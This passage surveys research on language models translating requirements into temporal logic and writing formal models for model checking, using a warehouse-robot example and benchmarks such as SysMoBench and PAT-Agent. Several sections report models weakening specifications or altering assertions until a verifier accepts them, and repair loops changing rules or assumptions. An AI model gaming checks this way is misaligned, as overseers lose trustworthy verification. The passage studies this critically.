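The tendency to approve also seems weaker when people judge one behaviour at a time. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the first survey's questions about whether a particular behaviour satisfies an LTL formula. Participants did better than in the capture-the-flag task, but they still found the questions harder when the correct answer was no.

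Reviewing a translation falls between these tasks. The reviewer does not have to work out whether the rules lead to success on a particular map, but does have to consider every behaviour on which the formula and the sentence might disagree. A manager who reads formula D, G(low → (¬accept W charge)), will probably picture a robot that stops taking jobs, drives to a charger and charges. That behaviour fits both the sentence and the formula, so the manager approves, even if the sentence was meant to forbid waiting forever without charging, which the formula allows.

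### Reviewing a language model's formula

If reviewers tend to approve, their approval is weak evidence that a formula is correct. Suppose 80% of a language model's formulas are correct, and a reviewer approves 90% of the correct ones and half of the wrong ones. Then about 88% of the approved formulas are correct, up from 80% before review, but roughly one in eight is still wrong. These rates are invented, because none of the experiments above had participants compare a language model's formula with the sentence it came from.

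No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how many errors reviewers miss in that comparison for temporal logic. The closest evidence is that the two experts who judged translations for Aruta and colleagues almost always agreed. This shows that specialists can be consistent, but both can still be wrong, and most companies do not have such specialists.

Several recent studies come close in other ways:

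- For *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 participants reviewed 70 pairs of program code and specifications. They rated the language model's specifications about as highly as the reference ones. Ratings do not show whether people would notice a wrong specification, and the comparison was with code rather than a written requirement.
- For *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten participants assessed specifications that language models had written from food-safety law in Gherkin, a structured form of plain English. They left 105 comments, 64 of which pointed out possible problems. People can clearly find faults in this kind of text, but the comments do not show how many they missed.
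- *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) uses the majority vote of three people as the standard for whether a generated specification contains an error. That measures how well language models agree with people, and treats the people as correct.

Some direct evidence that people miss errors comes from outside temporal logic. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports that two of 14 known errors in program specifications had passed human review. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a planned experiment to compare two specification languages by asking readers questions about specifications. One of the specifications contains a deliberately wrong clause to catch people who answer from memory.

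### Explanations, timelines and example traces

Researchers have tested English wording, decision trees and drawings of example paths most directly, and none of these aids significantly improved accuracy in capture the flag. There is less evidence for other aids.

Newcomb had each language model write a paragraph or two explaining its formula, and found these explanations particularly helpful for difficult translations. The researchers who made that judgement knew LTL, and they did not compare reviewers with and without explanations. An explanation could also make review worse, because a language model that misreads an exception may fluently explain the meaning it intended, and the reviewer may then check the explanation instead of the formula.

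Newcomb also recommends that non-expert developers use ltl2timeline, which draws a formula as a timeline. The program works from the formula itself, so the timeline does not depend on the language model's account of it. Newcomb did not test whether the timelines help reviewers. In their follow-up, Greenman and colleagues decided against giving students a different LTL visualiser because it "has not been validated" and could have caused misconceptions of its own.

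Many learners have already used example traces. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that asks people which of several formulas best matches an English sentence. A program creates the wrong options by introducing typical human errors, such as removing a G. When a learner picks a wrong option, the website shows a trace on which that formula and the correct one differ. A reviewer's task is similar, but the errors come from a different source.

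By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, and 23% of the answers were wrong. This error rate also covers questions about whether a trace satisfies a formula. The program's English may have caused some of the wrong answers, since it includes sentences such as "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds". The error rate does not show whether the traces help people learn or would help a reviewer.

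Siu and colleagues recommend showing people example behaviours alongside a specification and asking them to choose among several specifications instead of approving one. Hurley and colleagues suggest having a program find the edge cases. The three traces for the warehouse manager combine these ideas.

Nobody seems to have tested this combination on people reviewing a language model's formulas. The combination replaces the hardest part of the task, searching through all behaviours, with questions about single behaviours. But a trace that separates two similar formulas is usually an edge case, and Henkel and colleagues' participants did worst on edge cases. The manager has one advantage over those participants, who had to guess what a fixed phrase meant in HanforPL. The manager only has to say whether a robot that waits forever has followed the manager's own rule.

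## Writing the formal model of the agent

Suppose the manager chooses reading D, G(low → (¬accept W charge)). The model checker then needs either the agent's own program or a formal model of the agent to check against this formula. Engineers can extract a formal model from the agent's code or have a language model write one from a description.

Engineers who check an agent's program directly, as with AJPF, only have to model the agent's surroundings. But the checker has to support the language the program is written in. AJPF works on Java, so it can't check a robot whose decisions come from C++ or Python code.

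Engineers can extract a formal model from code using a translation proven correct, such as Yang and Holvoet's, but that one handles only one agent language. A language model can read code in almost any programming language, though engineers then need evidence that each formal model it writes matches the code.

When the formal model is written from a description, engineers can check it before any code exists and then build the agent from it. If the agent already exists, its description may be out of date, and a language model that sees only the description cannot detect this. Even so, most research has worked from descriptions. Of the 34 studies that Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed, only two focus on recovering models from code. In another study from the review, the language model writes the program, the formal model and a map between their parts together, so that a person can look up which code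 each part of the formal model represents.

### Two missing steps

In the warehouse robot's four-state formal model, the battery is low only in the waiting state, and from there the robot can only keep waiting or go to charging. Suppose the real robot's software has a bug that lets it take a job while it waits for a charger. The checker still proves D, because the formal model has no step from waiting to working. But the real robot can go from idle to working, then to waiting, and back to working, which violates D because the robot accepts a job on a low battery before it has charged. The proof is correct for the formal model, which doesn't include this behaviour.

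If the model instead omits the step from working to waiting, every reading of the rule passes. The robot then alternates between idle and working forever. The state waiting is still in the file, but no behaviour reaches it, so the battery is never low. All four readings begin with G(low → …), so A, B and C, which fail on the complete formal model, now pass along with D. G(low → accept) also passes, although it requires the robot to be taking a job whenever its battery is low.

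Both proofs went wrong because the formal models were missing behaviours. Extra behaviours do less harm, because an LTL specification has to hold for every behaviour in the model. If the model allows everything the real robot can do and some things it can't, a successful proof still applies to the robot, but the checker can return false alarms, which are counterexamples that could never happen.

### Testing for a vacuous pass

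The simplest test is to run the model checker on G ¬low, which means that the battery never runs low. If the formal model is missing the deleted step, the proof succeeds, and every rule about low batteries has passed vacuously. The proof fails on the complete formal model, and the counterexample (idle, working, waiting) shows the battery running low.

The same idea works for other parts of a formula. If the formula still passes with a part replaced by "false", that part made no difference to the result. Replacing `charge` in D gives G(low → G ¬accept), which means that a robot never takes another job once its battery has been low. This should fail, because the robot charges and goes back to work. If it passes, the formal model probably has no way to get from waiting to charging, and D held only because the robot was stuck.

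Engineers can also break the formal model on purpose to test it. Adding a step from waiting to working should make D fail. In the version where the robot never reaches waiting, D still passes after this change, which reveals the error.

*UPPAAi* (Dolog, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) connects a language model to UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks. The language model proposes formal models and specifications, and UPPAAL checks them. Dolog and colleagues recommend trusting a property only after it has failed on a deliberately broken variant of the model. In one of their seven case studies, a user asked Claude whether a conveyor belt sorts its boxes correctly. A sensor detects each black box and starts a timer, and a piston pushes the box off when the timer reaches 75. Boxes can follow each other at a distance of only 10, so a second black box can reset the timer before it reaches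 75, and the first box then rides past the piston. UPPAAL confirmed that this could happen.

Claude gave each box its own timer, and the property passed. It failed when Claude went back to a single timer, and again in a larger version with four timers for five black boxes, so the property does not pass in every version of the model.

That property was weaker than the original request that every box is eventually sorted. It required only that every box be sorted whenever nothing more can happen, so it would pass vacuously on a belt that never came to rest. Dolog and colleagues report that the intended final state was reachable in every variant they checked, which rules this out. They also warn that a language model may weaken a specification until it passes. Claude added 18 specifications and removed 12 during this session, so a reviewer would want to see the history as well as the final list.

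None of these tests would detect that the robot takes a job while waiting. Its formal model includes a low battery, and D fails once someone adds the missing step to the model. But someone has to look at the real robot or its code to learn that the step belongs there.

### SysMoBench

*Conformance* is agreement between the formal model's behaviour and the real system's. A common way to measure it is to record the system while it runs and split the recording into windows, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. A program tests whether the formal model allows the step in each window. The four-state formal model fails if the robot's log contains the window "waiting, takes a job, working". The version with the deleted step fails on "working, battery runs low, waiting". That version would pass on "waiting, charger free, charging", because the test starts each window in the recorded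 state, even if the formal model can never reach that state by itself.

In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) used recorded traces to test formal models that language models had written from the source code of eleven real systems. Four are parts of the Asterinas operating system, such as its locks. The other seven coordinate several computers. They include the code that keeps copies of the Etcd and Redis databases consistent, and the code that ZooKeeper servers use to elect a leader. The programs range from 175 to 5,360 lines.

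The language models wrote their formal models in TLA+, a language that companies such as Amazon and Microsoft use for the same purpose. A formal model in TLA+ lists variables, their starting values and the actions that change them, and a model checker called TLC explores the states the model can reach. The benchmark tests each formal model in four ways. The last column gives results for eleven newer language models. These results come from *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA*, a 2026 article that the benchmark's developers wrote for SIGOPS, an association of operating-systems researchers.

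| Test | What it measures | Results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | whether the parser accepts the text | near 100% for most |
| Execution | how many of the formal model's actions TLC can run without errors | 30% to 92% |
| Conformance | how well its steps match recorded traces | about 46% on average |
| Invariants | how many expert-written properties hold | about 41% on average |

The invariants include safety properties, such as "at most one process holds the lock", and liveness properties, such as "every process eventually releases the lock". In the 2025 tests, the formal models violated 8.3% of the safety properties but 41.9% of the liveness properties. Many of the models had missing or wrong assumptions about which actions must eventually happen. For the warehouse robot, the equivalent is whether a charger eventually becomes free, which A and C depend on but D doesn't.

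The averages cover very different systems. Nearly every language model did well on the simple locks. On the complex distributed systems, some produced formal models that TLC could not run, and the rest scored between 10% and 50% on conformance and invariants.

A high invariant score also means little if the formal model's behavior doesn't conform to the system's. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4's formal model of Etcd satisfied 69% of the invariants, which are properties that experts expect of Etcd, but matched the traces for only 7.7% of the actions. When the language model instead translated the code statement by statement, and a program helped reconstruct the control flow, the two scores rose to 92% and 15%.

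A blog post about the benchmark, also titled *SysMoBench* (2026), objects that conformance may penalise good abstraction. Someone modelling the warehouse robot might sensibly merge "drive to the charger" and "dock" into one step, but the formal model would then not match a trace that records both. Cheng and colleagues reduce this problem by listing, for each system, which actions a formal model must include and which it should leave out. But they acknowledge that a formal model coarser than the traces can still fail.

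### Textbook models

When the SysMoBench team asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, the result looked polished and ran without errors. But it was essentially the model in the appendix of the paper that introduced Raft, the protocol Etcd uses, and had little specific to Etcd's code. SIGOPS calls this "textbook modeling" and illustrates it with two mistakes Claude Sonnet made about ZooKeeper.

In an election, each ZooKeeper server keeps only the latest vote from every other server. Claude's formal model also kept the old votes, following a pattern common in textbooks, so it entered states that ZooKeeper never enters. When a real server receives a message from a later election round, it advances its own round number and then processes the message. The servers in Claude's model rejected such messages, so the model lacked states that occur in every election. Leaving out real states, like leaving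 out the step from waiting to working, is more dangerous for a proof than adding false ones.

Traces can expose a mistake in the formal model only if they record the behavior that the model gets wrong. In one run, the traces did not include one of the operations of an Asterinas lock, so the test could not check that part of the model. The same can happen with a robot's log. If all the chargers were free during the week of recording, the log can't be used to check how the model handles a robot that waits for a charger, or one that takes a job while waiting.

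### The JavaScript variant

Perhaps language models make these mistakes because they have seen little TLA+. Dubray (2026) tested this in *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* by asking four Claude models to write formal models in JavaScript, which is far more common. The first system they modeled was the Asterinas spinlock, a lock that a waiting process repeatedly tries to acquire. All four formal models passed the syntax, execution and invariant tests. The table shows their results on 28 windows from the real lock.

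| Written by | Distinct states reached | Windows passed (of 28) | Windows passed in which the state changes (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7 | 25 | 19 |
| Fable 5 | 7 | 14 | 8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 14 | 8 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

Haiku's formal model rejected every action and never left its first state, so it passed only the six windows in which nothing changes. It satisfied "at most one process holds the lock" vacuously, because no process ever got the lock. Counting the distinct states reveals this immediately.

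Fable's low score is harder to interpret. Its formal model failed every window in which a process releases the lock, and Dubray describes it as a lock that never releases. But the paper also explains that the release works when the formal model runs from its starting state. It failed in the test because each window sets only the visible variables, and the release also depended on a hidden one. That dependence makes the formal model harder to compare with logs, but it might not have affected a proof about the lock's behaviour from the starting state.

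The format mattered more than the programming language. The first format required a lot of bookkeeping code. In a simpler one, the language model writes a single function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. All 20 formal models in this format matched all 28 windows, and Haiku's average rose from 28.6% to 100%. TLA+ did equally well when the prompt fixed the variables and explained what each action does. On a second small system, a lock service, all 20 attempts in the simpler format passed every test. Engineers who want a formal model of a robot's decisions could likewise fix the list of variables and ask the language model only for the next-state function.

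The format did not help enough with Etcd, where none of 20 formal models passed every test. Most failures concerned the rule for granting votes, for which the language models again tended to write the textbook version. Four of Fable's five attempts matched all 97 windows but broke an invariant, because they omitted a limit on a number that arrives in messages from the leader. A comment in one correctly explained that a proper leader never sends a number above the limit, but the checker also tried messages that no proper leader would send. Whoever models the robot also has to decide whether to allow for false messages from its surroundings, such as a charger reporting that it is free when it isn't.

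After one round of feedback on the failures, six of the 20 formal models passed every test. Sonnet's repairs made three of its five formal models much worse, and one dropped from 95 matching windows to 59. Retesting only the reported faults would have missed this, so a repaired formal model needs a full retest. All four language models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

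### Repair with recorded traces

Language models do much better when they can run the tools and correct their own work. The SysMoBench team built Specula, a tool in which a language model reads the code, writes the formal model, compares it with traces and revises it. According to SIGOPS, Specula gets full marks for conformance and invariants on all the current SysMoBench tasks. The 46% average is therefore for language models working without this kind of help. However, the same team built the test and the tool, and full marks cover only the recorded traces and the listed invariants.

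*Specula* (2026) describes a larger trial on 48 systems, in which the tool had to repair its formal model for every system. Of the mistakes that the comparison with traces caught, 60.5% were in the formal model, 22.2% in the code added to record the system and 17.3% in the invariants. Most repairs took one round. Of the violations the checker then reported, 47.5% were real bugs in the systems and 48.8% were false alarms, which the tool used to correct the formal model or its invariants.

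Revising an invariant to fit the system can hide a bug. For one network program, Specula first assumed that a link's two gateways are never both on standby. The checker found four legitimate exceptions in turn, such as a handover after a failure, and Specula reasonably revised the invariant each time. But if a bug in the warehouse robot's code lets it take jobs on a low battery, a tool that treats the code as correct could revise the manager's rule to allow this. Evidence from the system can justify correcting the formal model, but the manager needs to approve any change to the rule.

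### What carries over to agents

SysMoBench covers locks and databases, and none of its systems contains a neural network or a sensor. Its method is easier to apply to autonomous agents than its scores are. A robot's software can log each choice the decision-maker makes and its beliefs before and after, and a program can split that log into windows. Comparing the formal model with these windows would show whether it matches the decisions, but not whether the beliefs were true.

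The scores could be better for agents, because a decision-maker like the warehouse robot's is much smaller than Etcd, and current language models do well on small systems. They could also be worse, because the benchmark uses open-source code that Cheng and colleagues intend language models to have seen in training, and the models won't have seen a company's private robot software.

Textbook modelling probably happens with robots too, although nobody seems to have measured it. A language model trained on many descriptions of well-behaved robots may write a formal model in which a robot waiting for a charger takes no jobs, even if the code doesn't enforce this. The formal model would then satisfy D even though the real robot violates it.

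The similarity is closest for teams of agents. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that language-model agents that share resources and exchange messages face the problems of distributed systems, such as deadlocks and missed handshakes. Their paper, *TraceFix*, uses counterexamples from TLC to repair the agents' coordination protocol before deployment.

### Formal models from English

Good evidence is scarcer for formal models written from a description alone. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open-weight language models with four kinds of prompt on 26 TLA+ examples from a public collection. The language models received the English comments from each example and had to write the formal model. With the best prompt for each measure, 26.6% of the attempts were well formed and 8.6% passed the TLC model checker.

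These figures are averages over many small or older language models, some with only one or two billion parameters. GPT-5, tested separately, wrote well-formed text for all 26 examples, and seven passed TLC. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote well-formed text for 24 examples, and three passed TLC.

A TLC pass, which Bisharat and colleagues call "semantic correctness", shows only that the checker ran and found no violation. Nobody compared the formal models with the English. A formal model that never leaves its first state could pass, as Haiku's did in the JavaScript study. The failures are also hard to interpret. With three of the four prompts, no attempt passed, and Bisharat and colleagues attribute at least 97% of those failures to technical problems, such as files that TLC could not find. With the fourth, most of the TLC failures came from invalid configuration files. The 8.6% could therefore overestimate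 or underestimate the share of formal models that were faithful.

Planetarium, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether language models can turn an English description of a planning problem into a formal one with the same meaning. The formal problem lists the objects, the facts at the start and the goal. GPT-4o's answers were well formed in 96.1% of cases but correct in only 24.8%. GPT-4o is several generations old, so these figures are out of date, but they show how many errors a parser can miss. For example, if a robot has to move a bench that is already at the loading dock, but the formal problem places it in storage, a planner will produce a plan that starts from the wrong location.

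In much of the literature, people find and fix the language model's mistakes by hand. In one study that Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed, GPT-4 translated diagrams of a system's states into a language for model checking. Its output never compiled on the first attempt, and the researchers corrected it before running the checker. A successful check after such corrections partly reflects the researchers' skill.

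Newcomb and Ochoa also found that many researchers judge the finished formal models by reading them, which limits how many they can test and makes the verdicts subjective. Several studies stopped once the formal model compiled and did not assess its meaning. Most studies in the review used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and the newest language model was GPT-5. Current language models probably need fewer corrections to produce a formal model that compiles. It is harder to tell whether they need fewer corrections to its meaning, because several studies never checked it.

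## Running the checker and correcting the agent

Suppose the manager chooses reading C, G(low → (¬accept U charge)). As before, the four-state robot fails it. In the counterexample, the robot is idle, then works, then waits forever for a charger.

An engineer can respond in three ways:

- Change the robot's rule, so that it takes a job only after reserving a charger. In the formal model, waiting then always leads to charging, and a robot without a reservation stays in idle. C holds, provided that the real robot gets the same rule and the other robots respect its reservations.
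- Assume that a charger always becomes free. The checker then ignores every behaviour in which the robot waits forever, and C holds for the rest. The proof does not apply to a warehouse where another robot stays parked at the only charger.
- Replace C with D, which allows the robot to wait forever. The counterexample no longer breaks the formula.

Only the reservation rule changes what the robot does. The other two responses may be reasonable, for instance if the warehouse has more chargers than robots, or if the manager decides that waiting is acceptable. But the checker reports success in all three cases, so an automatic repair loop has to record whether it changed the agent, the assumptions or the formula. The manager needs to approve any change to the last two.

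Language models sometimes change the formula so that it passes verification. *LiveFMBench* (2026) describes one that analysed a loop in a program incorrectly and altered the assertion it was supposed to prove so that the verifier would accept it. For *Re:Form* (2025), researchers trained a small language model on a verifier's feedback and then analysed 115 of its failures. In 60 of them, the specification was too weak. Many of these programs passed verification, but their specifications guaranteed less than the correct ones.

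*From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) separates the types of repair. Its system makes up to five attempts that change only the specification and up to three that change both the specification and the code. Once the proof succeeds, the system checks whether the result still matches the written requirement. This check is essential because the system tries changing the specification before changing the code.

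### Checking a plan with NuSMV or asking GPT-5

The checker's verdict on the agent can also be wrong if a language model wrote the checker's input. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, measured how often this happens. They used problems from the planning benchmark PlanBench, each of which describes in English a situation, the available actions, a goal and a proposed plan. Given one worked example, a language model wrote a formal model of the plan and an LTL formula, and the model checker NuSMV used them to check whether the plan was valid.

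In the formal model, every fact is a yes-or-no variable. An action changes the variables only if its preconditions hold, and the actions run in the order set by a variable called `stage`. The formula is F(goal), which means the plan eventually reaches the goal.

For comparison, Ramani and colleagues also asked the language models directly whether each plan was valid. Their accuracy figures exclude undecided cases, where NuSMV could not process what the language model had written. The last column below counts those cases as wrong, which gives 0.9589 × (1 − 0.0687) ≈ 0.893 for GPT-5 with NuSMV.

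| Method | Undecided | Correct, decided cases | Correct, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with NuSMV | 34.61% | 52.06% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5 with NuSMV | 6.87% | 95.89% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o asked directly | 0% | 80.37% | 80.37% |
| GPT-5 asked directly | 0% | 99.59% | 99.59% |

GPT-5 was more accurate without the checker and took about a third of the time. Most of the errors with the checker were rejections of valid plans. Of the plans NuSMV accepted, 99.44% were valid, but it accepted only 93.34% of the valid plans for which it returned a result. GPT-5's direct answers scored 99.65% on both measures, so using the checker did not prevent more bad approvals either.

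Formal verification adds an argument that people can inspect. An engineer who doubts the verdict can look up the preconditions GPT-5 wrote for an action, correct one and run the check again. If the plan fails, the counterexample shows the states the plan passes through. GPT-5 can also explain a direct answer, but no program can check that explanation.

This advantage depends on someone inspecting the formal model. Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's formal models passed verification without fully reflecting the plan. An unfaithful formal model can still produce the right yes-or-no answer, so fewer than 95.89% of GPT-5's formal models may have been faithful.

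The formula F(goal) is also weak because it only requires the plan to reach the goal eventually. A warehouse plan that takes a job on a low battery would pass if it still reached the goal. A plan with an impossible step might also pass. In the formal model Ramani and colleagues describe, an action whose preconditions fail changes nothing, so the plan can still reach the goal if it did not need that action.

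The task probably favours direct answers. The original PlanBench task is to explain why a plan fails, and Ramani and colleagues reduced this to a yes-or-no question. Each plan is a single finite sequence, which a language model can follow step by step. The experiment does not show how well GPT-5 would judge every behaviour of an agent without a checker.

### SpecVerify and NASA's tools

Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, compared a language model with an established NASA method on nine aerospace control systems from Lockheed Martin with 58 written requirements. In NASA's method, people rewrite each requirement in FRETISH and match its terms to variables in the system. A tool called CoCoSim then attaches FRET's formula to the system's design for checking.

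Wang and colleagues' SpecVerify gives the requirement and the system's C code to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. Claude writes a structured version of the requirement and turns it into assertions, which are conditions that must hold at particular points in the code. ESBMC, a model checker for C, then searches for a run of the code, up to a limited length, that violates an assertion.

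| | FRET and CoCoSim | SpecVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements formalised | 54 of 58 | 58 of 58 |
| Requirements with a verdict | 27 | 27 |
| False alarms | 2 | 0 |
| Misses | 6 | 2 |

SpecVerify has six fewer misses according to the paper's conclusion, but four fewer by these figures. Most requirements without a verdict timed out. For each method, 13 of the 27 verdicts come from one system, which Wang and colleagues had used as the training case for all the tools. On the other systems, each method reached a verdict on 14 of 45 requirements.

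Much of SpecVerify's advantage comes from ESBMC rather than Claude. The paper attributes six errors to CoCoSim's approximation of sine and cosine, and these probably explain all six of its misses. ESBMC also found a rounding bug that CoCoSim missed. The bug is in a program that picks the middle of three sensor readings by choosing the one closest to their average. Suppose the readings are about 1.8 × 10²⁴, 2.0 and 0.0000000002. The first is so large that the other two are lost to rounding when the computer adds them. The two smaller readings then appear equally far from the average, and the program picks the smallest instead of 2.0. CoCoSim calculates with exact fractions, so this error never occurs in its version of the program.

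Claude avoided a mistake that someone had made in the earlier NASA study. They had connected part of a check to a constant 0 instead of to the logic that adds 1, so the tool would have ignored cases in which an input exceeded 50.

People had also added the assumption that the aircraft weighs more than zero, which was missing from the requirements. Claude did not add it. The assumption is obviously true, but adding it is the same kind of change as assuming that a charger always becomes free, and a reader of the requirements would not know that the proof depends on it.

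Claude's properties were logically equivalent to the human ones for 46 of the 58 requirements. The other 12 include two misunderstandings and two missing assumptions, but also cases that the human team could not express in LTL. A ChatGPT version from the same period did much worse, with 23 faulty assertions and only 15 verdicts. Both models are now old, but the comparison shows that this approach could already compete with NASA's on small programs of at most 251 lines.

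### PAT-Agent and repair by counterexample

In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), feedback to a language model after a failed check worked 18.5 percentage points better when it included a concrete counterexample than when it only named the violated requirement. For the warehouse robot, the counterexample would add "the robot can wait forever" to "C failed". The repair prompt in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) also includes all earlier attempts and how they failed, to keep the language model from repeating them.

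*PAT-Agent* is an example of such a loop. Its users describe a system in English, list properties and state whether each one should hold. In the main example, a car should never be able to drive without its driver. The model checker finds that the owner can get in, start the engine and get out, and that the car can then drive off.

The tool ranks the actions in this counterexample by how likely they are to be at fault, giving higher ranks to those that occur late or often. Driving off is the last action in the counterexample, so the repair prompt suggests a stricter condition for it, such as requiring the driver to be in the car. The language model edits that part of the formal model, and the checker runs again.

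The developers tested the tool on 40 systems with 133 properties, using OpenAI's o3-mini to plan the formal models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write them. At first, 75% of the systems passed all their checks. This rose to 77.5% after one round of repair, 87.5% after two and 100% after five. With other pairs of language models, between 67.5% and 85% of the systems passed by the end.

The 100% is less impressive than it sounds, because the loop keeps editing the formal model until the checker gives the answers the user expects. Nobody tested the finished formal models on properties that the loop had not used. If the user forgets a requirement, nothing in the loop makes the formal model satisfy it.

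A study with 20 people, most of them new to this kind of modelling, gives some evidence that the tool helps. Half used it, and the others could use anything else, including language models. The first group's formal models gave the expected result for 96.9% of the reference properties, compared with 66.3% for the second group's. The first group also took less time, 12.9 minutes per system instead of 17.1. But the participants had the requirements in front of them, so this study did not test unseen properties either.

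In *Event-B Agent*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found a faulty formal model in which the model checker detected no violation. They had adapted PAT-Agent to another modelling language, Event-B, and asked for a search that finds the smallest value of a function. In the resulting model, the search started with a current value of 3 and never examined another, so it could finish only if the smallest value happened to be 3.

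Their own tool adds a theorem prover, which has to prove the property for every possible value. With GPT-5, it completed 97.86% of the required proofs across 27 systems. If a proof fails, the tool may tighten a condition in the formal model or add an *axiom*, a new assumption. It groups repairs by whether they change the formal model, the proof or both, and lists adding an axiom in the last group, so a reviewer could look there for assumptions that nobody had approved.

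### VeriPlan

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) lets ordinary users decide how strictly to apply their own rules. GPT-4 writes a plan, such as one for a dinner party or a week of appointments, and extracts rules from the user's request. It fits each rule into an LTL template and translates it back into English, and the user ticks the rules that are right. A model checker then tests the plan and reports any broken rules. GPT-4 gets up to three attempts at the plan in total.

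Each rule has a slider. If a rule is set to 100%, any plan that breaks it fails. At lower settings, the checker is less likely to test the rule, and the tool may accept a plan that breaks it and notify the user. Moving a slider therefore changes the requirement, as replacing C with D does, except that the user makes the change and can see it.

Users may still weaken a rule unnecessarily. In the paper's main example, a counsellor has to escort three relatives to another room, one at a time. The third cannot be left alone with either of the others. After several failed plans, the user lowers one rule to 50%, thinking that two relatives might walk over together. But the original rules already allow a solution:

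1. Take the third relative over.
2. Go back for the first, and bring the third back.
3. Take the second over.
4. Go back for the third.

GPT-4's failures showed only that it had not found this plan. A model checker could have searched all possible plans and shown the user that the rules did not conflict.

The templates can cause failures too. The template for the rule that nobody cooks the meatballs until the ingredients are mixed has the formula G(¬cook U mix). The G requires the part in brackets to hold at every moment, including after the mixing, so the cook may cook the meatballs only while mixing. A sensible plan that mixes first and cooks afterwards breaks the formula. Removing the G would fix it. A user who reads the English translation would probably miss the error, since "not cooked until mixed" sounds correct.

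Lee and colleagues tested the tool with 12 people recruited through university mailing lists. Each person worked on two of three tasks and tried four versions of the tool: the full one, one without sliders, one without the rule translator, and GPT-4 alone. Participants rated the full version significantly higher than GPT-4 alone for performance (p = 0.0013), satisfaction (p = 0.0101) and usefulness (p = 0.0257), but not for ease of use. Removing only the sliders significantly lowered the usefulness ratings (p = 0.047) but no others. Four participants did not understand what a given percentage did.

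These ratings measure how good the plans seemed to the participants. The study did not report how many plans were correct, so it is evidence that people like having a checker, not that the checker improved their plans.

### Training on verification results

Repairing one plan does not change the language model, which may make the same mistake in the next one. Researchers have therefore also used verification results to train the model. In an early example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) asked Llama2-7B, a small language model, for instructions on driving tasks. They converted each answer into a controller, a small automaton that chooses the car's actions, and used a model checker to test the controllers against 15 traffic rules. They then trained the model on about 3,000 pairs of answers to the same task, with the answer that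 satisfied more rules marked as better. The share of rules satisfied rose from 60% to 90%.

One of the language model's original answers for turning right at a traffic light was to look for traffic from the left, then look for pedestrians on the right, and then turn. The model checker found that another car could arrive from the left during the second look, and the controller would turn without looking left again. After training, the language model's answer was to check for both at once and turn only if the way was clear.

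Counting satisfied rules is a crude measure because it gives a minor rule as much weight as one that protects pedestrians. It can also reward doing nothing, since a car that stops and never moves again satisfies all five rules printed in the main text, including the one against turning right when a pedestrian is there.

Yang and colleagues argue that the verified controllers are as safe on real roads as in simulation if the car's vision software is equally accurate in both. But equally accurate software can still make different mistakes in each setting. The proof also assumes that the controller gets correct information and that every action succeeds. Training does not guarantee that the model's next answer will be correct, so each new controller still needs to be checked.

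Later systems use verification results differently. *LAD-VF* (2025) calculates the share of violated specifications and uses it to revise the prompts, leaving the language model as it is. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SLoSa*, train small language models for robots with a reward that depends on how a plan fails:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unreadable plan | −1 |
| Impossible action | −0.9 to −0.7 |
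| Broken safety rule | −0.6 to −0.4 |
| Safe plan that misses the goal | −0.3 to −0.1 |
| Safe plan that reaches the goal | 1 |

A plan that breaks a safety rule always scores lower than a safe plan that fails to reach the goal, however close the unsafe plan gets. This avoids one weakness of scoring plans by counting rules.

After training on correct example plans, the language models had success rates of 59% to 67%. Training with the reward then raised those rates to between 70.5% and 76%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 26.5% and 31% on the same tasks, but they had no special training and had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

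The reward mainly taught the language models to avoid impossible actions. Even before this stage, at most 1% of their plans broke a safety rule, largely because Xu and colleagues had kept only training problems in which the obvious plan breaks the safety rule and another plan works. After training on these problems, 0.8% of the plans that reached the goal broke a rule, compared with 80% after training on examples without safety rules.

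A repair loop with up to three rounds raised the success rate of one trained language model from 74% to 77.5%. In a test with a real robot arm that stacks blocks, the verifier accepted 19 of 30 plans, and the arm completed 14 of those 19. In the other five, it placed a block badly or could not reach high enough.

Training or repair can also make an agent violate a requirement it previously met. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), a language model writes the numerical weights of a small neural network that chooses a vehicle's actions. One requirement was to keep a fuel reserve. In one of six runs, a repair based on examples of the best actions raised the network's accuracy to 98.4% but caused it to violate this requirement. The model checker detected the violation, and one more repair fixed it.

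### Building a controller from the formula

A program can construct an agent that satisfies a formula from the start, instead of repairing an existing agent until it does. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, do this for a two-wheeled vehicle that moves between coloured regions. They first divide the vehicle's continuous movements into a finite number of states. A language model then translates the user's instruction into LTL, and a conventional program translates the formula back into English, which the user confirms.

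The rest of the process needs no language model. A program turns the formula into an automaton and combines it with the formal model of the vehicle. It then treats the problem as a game in which the controller picks the actions and the surroundings may respond in the worst possible way. The program works backwards to find the *winning set*, which contains all the states from which the controller can always satisfy the formula, and derives the controller's strategy from it.

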